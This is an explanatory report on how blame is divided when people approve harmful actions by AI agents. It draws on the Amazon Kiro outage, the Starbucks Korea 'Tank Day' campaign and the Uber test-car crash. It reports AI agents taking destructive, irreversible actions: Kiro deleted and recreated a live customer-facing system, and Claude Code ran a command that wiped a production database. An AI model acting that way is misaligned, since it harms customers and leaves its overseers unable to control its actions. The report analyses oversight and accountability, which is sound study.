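# Who gets blamed when a human approves a harmful action proposed by an AI agent

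## What an approval is, and the forms that blame takes

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as changing files or sending orders, rather than only answering questions. Many organizations that use agents require a person to approve risky actions before the agent takes them. When an approved action causes harm, people disagree about whether to blame the person who approved it, the organization that deployed the agent, or the company that built it. Engineers, lawyers and sociologists have had similar disagreements for decades about autopilots and reactor control rooms, and much of what they learned also applies to AI agents.

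In a hypothetical case, a company that sells booking software uses an AI agent to clean up its cloud servers. Late one afternoon, the agent asks an engineer to approve deleting a database called "bookings-old", which is listed as unused. The engineer has answered forty such requests since lunch, nearly all harmless, and she approves this one. The database holds live records for several hundred customers, and the newest backup is a month old.

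The engineer is the approver, the frontline person whose consent lets a proposed action go ahead. She controlled the answer to one request and knew only what the screen showed her about the database. Her employer is the deployer, the organization that puts an AI system to use and sets the conditions under which people approve its actions. The employer let the agent reach live data, and decided how many requests one engineer would handle in an afternoon and how often backups ran. The designer is the company or team that built the AI system or the approval screen. Here the designer chose to show a name and a button, but not the number of records, the date of last use or a warning that nobody could undo the deletion.

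Deployers decide in some detail when an agent must ask for approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computing jobs. At its "assist" level, the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the default, the agent works freely inside the user's own project but has to ask before making riskier changes elsewhere or submitting any job. At "autopilot", it never asks. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that how much an agent does without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, and that developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They also raise a problem that nobody has fully solved. An agent that asks only about consequential actions has to recognize them first, and the user gets no chance to refuse any that it misses.

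### Single actions, standing permission and finished work

The hypothetical engineer approved a single action. This gave her precise control, since the deletion would not have happened without her click. Her knowledge was much more limited, because a request to approve one action seldom includes the steps that led up to it.

Something close to this happened to Alexey Grigorev in February 2026, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud servers and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built. He had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform built a set of duplicates, and he asked the agent to remove them. The agent said it would run "terraform destroy", because Terraform could most cleanly remove what it had created. That seemed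 logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. He hadn't noticed that the agent had unpacked an archive from his old computer and swapped in an older state file, which listed his live course platform. The command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it a day later. Letting a command run is a little different from clicking a button to approve it, but Grigorev had the same problem as the engineer. The command itself was reasonable, and what made it disastrous had happened several steps earlier.

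Standing permission is access granted in advance that lets an agent act without asking each time. The person who grants it must judge whole classes of action before any of them happens, and afterwards can only watch or withdraw the permission. People can easily grant more than they intend. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule exempting some commands from approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules exempted anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice exempts nearly everything.

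Harm under standing permission can also build up from actions that would each have passed inspection. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a professor whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and declines low-priority meetings. No single refusal matters, but over some weeks the refusals cut a student off from supervision. Reviewing each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. They propose that the professor write down the agent's purposes, its limits and when it should ask her, then inspect what it did and revise the instructions. How well this works depends on whether she actually does the inspection.

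Sign-off on a finished product comes at the end of the process, when the approver receives code, a report or a court filing and decides whether to release it. She can see the whole result, usually has time to read it, and can send it back. But she may not be able to tell how the agent produced it, and checking it properly can mean redoing much of the work. She also can't undo anything the agent did to live systems along the way. People seem to look harder at larger pieces of work: Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions. However, most single actions are probably safe, so a low rejection rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

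The mix of approval types is changing quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode an automated check, rather than the user, decides which of the agent's actions go ahead. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For much other work, people now make their decisions when they choose the settings at the start and review the product at the end, so an approver may have to answer for an action she never saw.

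### Who imposes blame, and what it is for

Five forms of blame matter here, and different people impose them. Workplace discipline comes from the engineer's employer, who can warn, demote or dismiss her. Professional sanctions come from the body that controls entry to an occupation, such as a nursing board or, for lawyers, a court. Most software engineers have no license to lose. Civil liability arises when a customer sues and a court or tribunal orders someone to pay. A criminal conviction requires the state to prosecute and a judge or jury to find the defendant guilty. Public criticism can come from anyone, including journalists, colleagues and the company's own press office, and follows no procedure. Commenting on Grigorev's account, one reader thanked him for his honesty and another advised him to "put the shovel down sooner".

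One event can bring different forms of blame to different parties. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin draws this contrast in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

Blame also differs from causation. Grigorev's loss had many causes. He had put two projects into one setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month. He had left a file on an old computer, the agent had swapped state files, and nothing protected the database from deletion. If any one of these had been different, the data would probably have survived. Fortune (2026) identified the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev wrote "This incident was my fault" and named his over-reliance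 on the agent first. Both accounts relied on the same facts. Choosing one cause as the fault also requires a judgment about what somebody should have done, given what they could have known.

The duty to compensate is also separate, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays whether or not it was careless. Negligence requires carelessness, which American courts often test for with the Learned Hand formula. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L. Suppose daily backups would have cost the booking company $2,000 a year, and it had a 1% yearly chance of losing the database, at a loss of $1 million. Then P ×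 L is $10,000, well above $2,000, so skipping the backups was negligent. The engineer's click to approve the action is not part of that calculation. Htin argues that the formula gives little guidance when a person checks an AI system's output, because nobody has settled how much checking is reasonable. Where the machine detects patterns that people cannot perceive, the burden of verifying its output has no obvious limit, and courts may simply reason backwards from the accident.

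Baum and colleagues add a distinction, useful outside court, between being answerable and being blameworthy. Whoever set an agent's limits is answerable when it does harm, meaning that others may demand an explanation for those limits, and she owes it even if she did nothing wrong. Being blameworthy, or a fit target for resentment, requires more than being answerable.

### The moral crumple zone, and "the AI did it"

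Blame often goes no further than the person nearest the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) offers an explanation. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology. Her two main cases involve older automation, not AI.

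At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

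Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots, who had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer discarded the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but American headlines were about the pilots.

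Elish traces this to the way rules define the human's job. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does. Certification standards count an autopilot as working properly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. She thinks the idea covers more than scapegoating, which is blaming one person for a failure to which others contributed as much or more, because a scapegoat can be chosen after the fact, while these rules expose the pilot to blame before takeoff.

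She also gives a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed patients in six known accidents in the 1980s. The display had indicated to technicians that no dose had been delivered, the software had plainly malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when the news breaks immediately and they could see that something was wrong.

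Elish chose her two accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. She limits her claim to perceptions of blame, mostly American, and leaves legal liability aside. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made matters worse. The operators and pilots closely resemble a person approving an agent's action in one respect, since all of them depend on displays that somebody else designed. The resemblance is weaker when it comes to time. The crew of Flight 447 had a little over four minutes and had to keep flying, while an engineer looking at an "approve" button can usually wait and ask someone. Courts have not yet settled how much that difference matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that none has so far divided responsibility between the organization behind an agent and the person who reviewed its proposals.

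The opposite worry is that "the AI did it" will excuse everyone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates her four reasons: many people contribute to one outcome, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, companies own software without accepting liability for it, and people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, see the last of these in the word "autonomous". If the booking company announces that an autonomous agent deleted the records, the announcement sounds like an explanation but names none of the people who chose the agent's permissions and decided to deploy it. This defense can fail, as it did in 2024 when Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had given a customer wrong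 information about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the customer C$812. That was an easy case, with one victim, one wrong answer and no employee between the chatbot and the customer.

Both worries can apply to the same incident. The booking company could dismiss its engineer and also tell its customers that the agent malfunctioned. Whether it blames the engineer or the agent, nobody asks who gave the agent access to live data or who designed a screen that showed so little.

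### Reporting, and four questions for each case

Part of the engineer's mistake was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a mock fire followed a robot toward a blocked exit, past a clearly marked way out, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Such a common tendency is a weak reason to single out one engineer. It also gives an organization good reason to find out how often the same thing nearly happens, and the organization depends on its staff for that information.

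Staff file an incident report to describe an error or hazard so that their organization can learn from it. A near miss is an error that someone caught, or that by luck did no harm. If the engineer had clicked "reject", the company would have had a near miss, and only she would have known that the agent mislabels live databases. Whether she reported it might depend on what she expected to happen to her. A just culture is a policy of not punishing people for honest errors but holding them accountable for reckless or malicious acts. Some hospitals have formal procedures for telling these apart.

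Four questions help to compare one case with another.

1. What could the approver see? Medsker and Virmani would have the request include the agent's reasons, the data it used and whether anyone can reverse the action.
2. What could the approver have done? She needs time to think, and a refusal that the system actually enforces. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.
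3. Who set those conditions? Usually the deployer or the designer did, sometimes months earlier, and occasionally, as with Grigorev, it was the approver.
4. What happened to reporting afterwards? Punishment can have a chilling effect, a fall in reporting caused by fear of what will happen to those who report. If the engineer's colleagues see her dismissed, the next one to catch a mislabeled database may click "reject" and tell nobody.

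## Two company incidents: Amazon's Kiro outage and Starbucks Korea's tumbler campaign

In 2026 two large companies had to explain publicly how their staff had let AI-assisted work go wrong. Amazon attributed an outage to "user error" and named nobody. The owner of Starbucks Korea dismissed the chain's chief executive on the day the trouble began. Amazon's case involved an AI agent. At Starbucks Korea, employees asked an AI for ideas and people did everything else, so that case is mainly useful for judging how much approval is worth when many people sign off.

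### What Kiro did, and two accounts of why

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, sells by subscription and uses internally. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, let Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this on February 20, 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account and Amazon's replies.

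The harm was small. Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, failed in only one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, and Amazon says no customer inquired about it. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is also a common repair, because a fresh copy clears faults that have built up in the old one. On a live system, though, customers have no service until the rebuild finishes.

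Amazon responded quickly in a blog post that GeekWire described as unusually pointed. The company blamed the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that determines which commands an account can run). It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

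The employees who spoke to the newspaper described the same permissions differently. They said AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same access, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. One senior employee said engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee was including a second incident, which reportedly involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon denies that any second event affected AWS.

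Amazon and the employees both say that the agent could do more than it should have been able to, but they disagree about whether to call that an engineer's mistake. Outsiders can check very little of either account. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it. The employees spoke anonymously, and Amazon has a commercial interest in defending its product.

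### What somebody actually approved

Any of three barriers could have prevented the deletion, though Amazon's explanation concerns only the first. With a narrower role, the cloud system would have rejected the command, whatever Kiro had planned. With stricter settings, Kiro would have stopped and asked the engineer. A required second approval would have brought in a colleague who was not already absorbed in the problem.

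Neither side has described an engineer reading a request to delete the environment and agreeing to it. Amazon stressed that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* took this to mean that the AI had not bypassed the engineers. But Amazon also told CRN that users configure which actions Kiro can take, and it has not said how this engineer had configured it, so the default may not have applied. If the engineer had seen the request and clicked "yes", Amazon would have had a strong reason to mention it, because it would support the claim of "user error". The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" also suggests that nobody approved the deletion.

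This was most likely a case of standing permission, in which someone agreed to let Kiro fix a problem and left the method to the agent.

On that reading, it is unclear which user made the error. It could be the engineer who set Kiro to work, or whoever configured the role, perhaps months earlier and for another purpose. "Broader permissions than expected" suggests that somebody was mistaken about the role, but Amazon does not say who. If the engineer was mistaken, they could not have known that Kiro might perform a deletion.

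### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon's point is correct as a claim about permissions. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand or with a script, so a rule aimed only at AI would have left those risks in place. The main safeguard Amazon added, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, isn't limited to AI. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

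Broad permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why Kiro chose it over a gentler repair. With a script, the author decides what gets deleted. An engineer might have made the same choice as Kiro, but most would at least pause before taking down a system that customers were using. An organization can give its engineers more access than they need for years without an accident, because it relies on their caution as well as on formal limits. If an agent then inherits that access without the same caution, the same permissions become more dangerous.

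Critics have pointed to the peer review requirement, and The Decoder wrote that adding safeguards only after the incidents is hard to reconcile with a claim of simple user error. The timing alone is weak evidence, because a sensible company adds protection after any accident, including one caused by pure carelessness. If outsiders treat every new safeguard as an admission of fault, companies will also have a reason to add fewer of them. The employees' account makes the criticism much stronger. If AWS normally required a second approval for such changes, it had already judged that one engineer's consent was not enough. It then let an agent make the same kind of change with one engineer's consent, or less. Whoever set the rules, rather than the engineer at the keyboard, made that decision or failed to notice it.

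Amazon had also been pressing its staff to use Kiro. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. Nobody has shown that the goal influenced this engineer, but an inquiry into the outage should examine whether it did.

Amazon designed and deployed Kiro and employed the approver, so it had a commercial interest in how it described the outage. Calling it "user error" clears the product. This looks like Elish's moral crumple zone, except that Amazon never identified the user. But Amazon doesn't always defend its automation. It blamed a bug in its own automation software for a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025.

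A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over Amazon's retail website. The Financial Times reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that an internal briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any such requirement. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool, and that in this one an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error and "unrelated to AI", even though the advice came from an AI tool. But it also said that its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocked both rebuttals and thought that Amazon had gone from "informing" to "coping".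 The March statement is still more candid than the earlier one, because it attributes part of the failure to the organization.

No disciplinary action over the December outage has been made public. Amazon says it reviews incidents, whether or not customers noticed them, through an internal process called Correction of Error so it can learn from each one.

### When people approve every step but not the outcome

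*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) uses the Kiro outage as an example in a wider argument about approval. It distinguishes between tasks, operations and outcomes. People give an agent a task in ordinary language, such as "fix this fault". Permission systems deal in operations, the particular commands that an agent may run or must ask about. The harm is an outcome, such as a service that customers can't reach. A person can approve the task and every operation without ever approving the outcome, because nobody asked them about it. Huang imagines an approval record that shows forty-seven green lights but gives no hint of the outcome.

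The booking company from the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose its agent asks to pause the nightly backup because it would slow down other work on the database, and the engineer agrees. The agent next asks to copy the customer records to a new server, and then to delete the old copy to save money. Each request is sensible on its own. But if the copying silently dropped a few hundred records, the deletion destroys the only complete set, and the recent bookings aren't in any backup. The engineer needed to see the three requests together, and somebody needed to count the copied records before the old ones were deleted. Reading each request more carefully would have helped her very little.

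Huang's problem differs from that of having too many actions to review, because there may be no single harmful action to find. If each of forty-seven actions independently had a 1% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^47, or about 38%. In that case, a tireless approver could in principle find and refuse any harmful one.

The argument fits Kiro only partly. Deleting a live environment is a single drastic operation that an ordinary confirmation request might well have stopped, and there is no public evidence that a chain of approved steps led up to it. Huang's narrower observation fits better: Amazon's engineers authorized Kiro to help, but nobody authorized it to judge that deletion was the right repair. The main argument fits Grigorev's lost database more closely, because he let a reasonable command run after an earlier step had changed what it would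 destroy.

Huang proposes having people approve the result they want before the agent starts. Some coding tools, including Kiro as CRN describes it, already work from a written specification of this kind, so having the remedy available did not prevent this outage. It is not public whether the engineers wrote a specification that day, and one might not have prevented the outage anyway. If it had asked only for "a working Cost Explorer", deleting and recreating the environment would have met it, some 13 hours later. The specification would also have had to require that the service stay up in the meantime, and people often forget to write down conditions that seem obvious to them.

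Huang also draws a stricter test from a Google DeepMind framework. If nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction is a license and not a task. Most instructions to agents would fail this test, but it is still useful for assigning blame because it directs attention to who granted the license and how broad they made it.

### Why "Tank Day" gave offence

In May 1980, South Korea's military rulers sent troops and tanks to crush a pro-democracy uprising in the southern city of Gwangju. Official figures record 165 civilians killed in the crackdown and 376 more who later died of their injuries, according to Malay Mail (2026). Many Koreans believe the true toll was higher. The country commemorates the uprising every May 18.

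On May 18, 2026, Starbucks Korea held a "Tank Day" to promote a line of stainless-steel tumblers called "SS Tank". The slogan invited customers to put the tumbler down on the desk with a "tak", the Korean word for a sharp thwack. Police had used the same word in 1987 to explain the death of Park Jong-chol, a student activist they had tortured to death. They claimed he died after investigators hit the desk with a "tak". Most Korean adults would recognize this reference and the campaign's reference to a massacre. *Police raid Starbucks' South Korean HQ over ad campaign that evoked massacre* (Kim, 2026) explains both.

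Bizhankook's *The True Cause of the 'Tank Day' Incident* reports that Starbucks's American headquarters had named the tumbler. The Korean owner said the name referred to a water tank. According to Inside Retail (2026), the e-commerce team chose the name "Tank Day" on April 15 and scheduled the campaign for Monday, May 18, because online sales were stronger on weekdays. It picked this tumbler over two other products because the tumbler had the best stock and sales projections. The team added the slogan on May 8 without telling the planning executive or senior management.

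Employees told the company's investigators that they had asked an AI for suggestions and had never thought of the anniversary. Much of the later commentary treats the slogan as the AI's work. Engelland (2026), in *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era*, writes that the team took one of the AI's suggestions, but at the company's press conference it was still unclear whether the team had used any of them. The company did not blame the AI. It cited the employees' account as evidence of their intent, since people asking an AI for catchy phrases were probably not planning to insult the dead.

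Huang's argument fits this campaign better than it fits the outage. One office named a cup, and a team in another country picked a day with good sales and then a catchy phrase. Each choice had an ordinary commercial reason, but together they evoked a massacre and a torture death. Unlike the booking company's engineer, however, the people approving the campaign did not have to reconstruct a sequence of hidden steps, because they could read the name and the date. "Tank Day" on May 18 was already offensive in April, before anyone wrote the slogan.

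### Four stages and seven signatures

The proposal went from the person in charge to the team leader, the division head and finally the chief executive. Seven people approved it, and none objected. The company's investigation found that some approved it routinely without opening the attached design. Lawyers had reviewed earlier campaigns, but the company skipped legal review for this one to save time.

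The approvals at Starbucks Korea offered far less protection than seven independent checks would have. If seven people each had an even chance of noticing a problem and looked independently, all seven would miss it only once in 128 times. But a person who does not open the file has almost no chance of noticing what is in it. Those who did open it may have assumed that earlier signers had checked, and colleagues in one company tend to share blind spots. When each person signed is also unclear. Anyone who signed before May 8 could not have seen the slogan, and a company official told Bizhankook that staff do not normally report individual phrases to the chief executive.

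The workload is similar to that of the engineer with her forty requests. Starbucks Korea ran 222 promotions in 2025, more than one every two days, and 16 were running in April 2026. The company said its e-commerce team had focused on sales while handling a large number of weekly events and had let the campaign through without proper review, according to Newswav's *Starbucks sees sharp drop in Korean sales after 'Tank Day' marketing backlash*.

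Starbucks Korea also had an AI-based tool for checking phrases and schedules. People inside the company told Bizhankook that having the tool made the final reviewers less careful, because they felt that somebody or something had already checked. This is an indirect form of automation bias, since the reviewers were trusting a check they had not seen. Industry insiders thought the tool could catch typing errors but would have trouble detecting a historical association between a date and a word. The team did not ask the AI it had used for slogans to check the campaign. Engelland, who writes for the Thomson Reuters Institute, argues that this AI would have spotted the problem at once if anyone had shown it the finished campaign. He reports no test, but he is very probably right about current general-purpose models, which can describe what happened in Gwangju.

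### Who lost their jobs at Starbucks Korea

According to Financial News (2026), Starbucks Korea first tried renaming the event "Tank Tumbler Day", then canceled it within hours as the anger grew. Shinsegae Group, which owns 67.5% of the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sohn Jeong-hyun, the same day. The Asia Business Daily's *'Tank Day' Controversy on May 18... Yongjin Chung Dismisses Starbucks Korea CEO* reports that the executive who had planned the event also lost their job. Shinsegae presented its findings only on May 26, after its auditors had examined fifteen people.

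| Who | Part in the campaign | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chung Yong-jin, chairman of Shinsegae | None reported | Apologized publicly and took formal charge of the subsidiary that runs Starbucks Korea |
| Sohn Jeong-hyun, chief executive | Last of the four approval stages | Lost the job on May 18 |
| Executive in charge of planning | Planned the event | Lost the job at the same time |
| Five e-commerce employees | Proposed the name, date and slogan | Shinsegae took them off their duties; further discipline depends on the police |
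| Remaining approvers | Signed off | None public |
| Store staff | None | Had to attend history training |

Bizhankook's *Approved without even opening the attachment* is the clearest source on the five employees. Shinsegae said it would discipline them further and pursue civil and criminal liability if the police found they had meant to disparage the uprising. Accounts differ on what happened to the division head. Engelland counts the head among those removed, but also writes that the decision was pending the rest of the inquiry.

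The most senior person in the approval chain was punished first, although the idea of a moral crumple zone predicts that the most junior people will take the heaviest blame. This was partly custom, since Starbucks Korea had also changed its chief executive after an earlier scandal over hazardous substances in a promotional bag. Shinsegae also acted very quickly. It dismissed two executives eight days before it presented any findings, and then reported that nobody had told the planning executive or senior management about the slogan. The executives still bore some responsibility, because the name and date were offensive even without the slogan, the chief executive had approved the proposal, and they ran a company in which people could sign without looking. But Shinsegae could not have known on the first day how much each of them had seen.

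The chairman said at the press conference that he was responsible. Gwangju's mayor, Kang Gi-jung, accused him of hiding behind his employees. In June the group announced that Chung would become head of E-Mart, the subsidiary that operates Starbucks Korea, and Yonhap's *Shinsegae chief to become co-CEO of Starbucks Korea after botched marketing* (2026) describes this as a show of commitment to overseeing the chain. Chung therefore gained a formal post, while the chief executive lost one. One can read this as accountability, because it ties him by name to what the company does next, but the consequences for him were much lighter than for those who were dismissed.

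Some of the burden fell on store employees who had nothing to do with the campaign. All the stores closed early on June 22 so that staff could watch a recorded history lesson. Engelland considers this a diversion, because headquarters, not the baristas, had made the decision. The leader of a newly formed union told Jung (2026, *Starbucks union leader says 'Tank Day' fiasco deepened strain on workers*) that the affair had put more strain on employees.

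Engelland borrows a distinction from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. After a failure, people can punish those closest to the mistake, or they can assume that the mistake seemed sensible to those people and ask why. Engelland thinks that Starbucks Korea did only the former and that the dismissals "changed nothing". That is too harsh, because the company also announced changes to its procedures. Herald Business reported an overhaul of how it verifies marketing, and *Shinsegae chairman to receive history lesson over 'Tank Day' fiasco* (Ko, 2026) reported a checklist for social sensitivity. Whether these measures will work depends on how many promotions the company runs. A checklist is one more attachment, and people who approve a campaign every other day may learn to tick it without reading.

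### One operator and seven approvers

Each company's statements about fault were nearly the opposite of its actions. Amazon described an individual's mistake, but it publicly punished nobody and changed a rule that applies to everyone. Shinsegae said that the incident "went beyond the question of whether individual employees were at fault", but it had already dismissed two people. A company's explanation of an incident is therefore a poor guide to who will bear the consequences.

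The size of the public reaction probably explains more of the difference than the quality of anyone's work. Cost Explorer failed for some customers in one region, and nobody complained to Amazon. Starbucks Korea's weekly payments fell by 26.3%, and the country's president condemned the campaign. By October the company had refunded 76 billion won on prepaid cards and issued coupons to nearly 16 million members (선, 2026, *스타벅스 '탱크데이' 보상쿠폰···10명 중 4명만 썼다*). Under that pressure, dismissing someone shows the public that the company has acted, whether or not it has found the cause. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and the companies differ in country, industry and what they choose to disclose.

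The number of approvers also changes the argument about fault. It is much easier to believe that a more careful person would have prevented the harm when one engineer let an agent act unchecked than when seven people in a row approved the same thing. With seven, the failure must lie largely in something they shared, such as the pace of work or a habit of signing unread files. Yet Engelland cites a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey in which 47% of respondents placed final responsibility for an AI-assisted error on the individual professional.

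Amazon responded to its outage by adding an approver, but Starbucks Korea already had seven when its incident occurred. Peer review could still help at AWS, because a second engineer who understands the system might well ask why an agent needs to delete it. But the reviewer has to see the planned deletion, have time to think about it, and not count on someone else to catch a mistake. If reviewers see only a colleague's name and a request for access, they will be approving another standing permission, and the agent will still choose how to do the task.

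Neither company has published anything on whether staff now report more problems or fewer. At Starbucks Korea, the investigation ran short of information. Three of the five e-commerce employees refused to hand over their phones, citing privacy. Some of the company's chat records had already expired, according to 구 (2026), in *'탱크데이' 누가 기획했나…경찰, 스타벅스 본사 압수수색*. Victims' groups had by then filed complaints of insult and defamation, and in August the police searched the headquarters for the missing material, after prosecutors had turned back an earlier request for a warrant. Even if the employees had nothing to hide, they had little reason to volunteer how the slogan came about, because their employer had dismissed two executives before asking what happened and was threatening legal action against anyone who had acted on purpose.

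## Drivers and car makers: the Uber test crash and the Tesla Autopilot verdict

The engineers at Amazon probably let an agent work without reading each of its commands. People who drive partly automated cars do something similar. In two American crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla, the driver was supervising a car that would keep going unless somebody stepped in. Neither driver approved individual proposals, but doing nothing had the same effect as approving them.

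The two driving systems differ from today's AI agents and from each other. Uber was testing a system that did all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. Tesla's Autopilot, as sold in 2019, was a driver-assistance system, and the driver had to watch the road the whole time. Drivers also have only seconds to react. But like a person who approves an AI agent's actions, the driver is formally in charge of a machine that is usually right, and has little to do until it makes a mistake that only they can stop.

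### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was alone in the car, sitting in the driver's seat. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents for the US government and does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor data and a camera facing the driver.

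| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down toward the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
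| 1.2 | "Bicycle", directly ahead; system holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automated control ends | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object with no direction of travel even though she was walking steadily across the road. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not predict that she would be fully in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

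Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car had travelled about 60 feet, and even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The alarm sounded about 12 feet before impact.

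Vasquez could have responded better than the software did. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle at the roadside, from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but the investigators also found that streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough and that nothing blocked the view.

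### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a British research center also found, in a track test with a crash dummy, that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

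Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the system did. It then gave both tasks to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough to allow this, and that the change let it run more cars. In Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), former employees remembered leaders demanding that operators "crush miles", and some had heard that the company wanted to spread its labor costs over more miles. Uber denies that cost was a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said his fellow trainers were "very uneasy" about the change.

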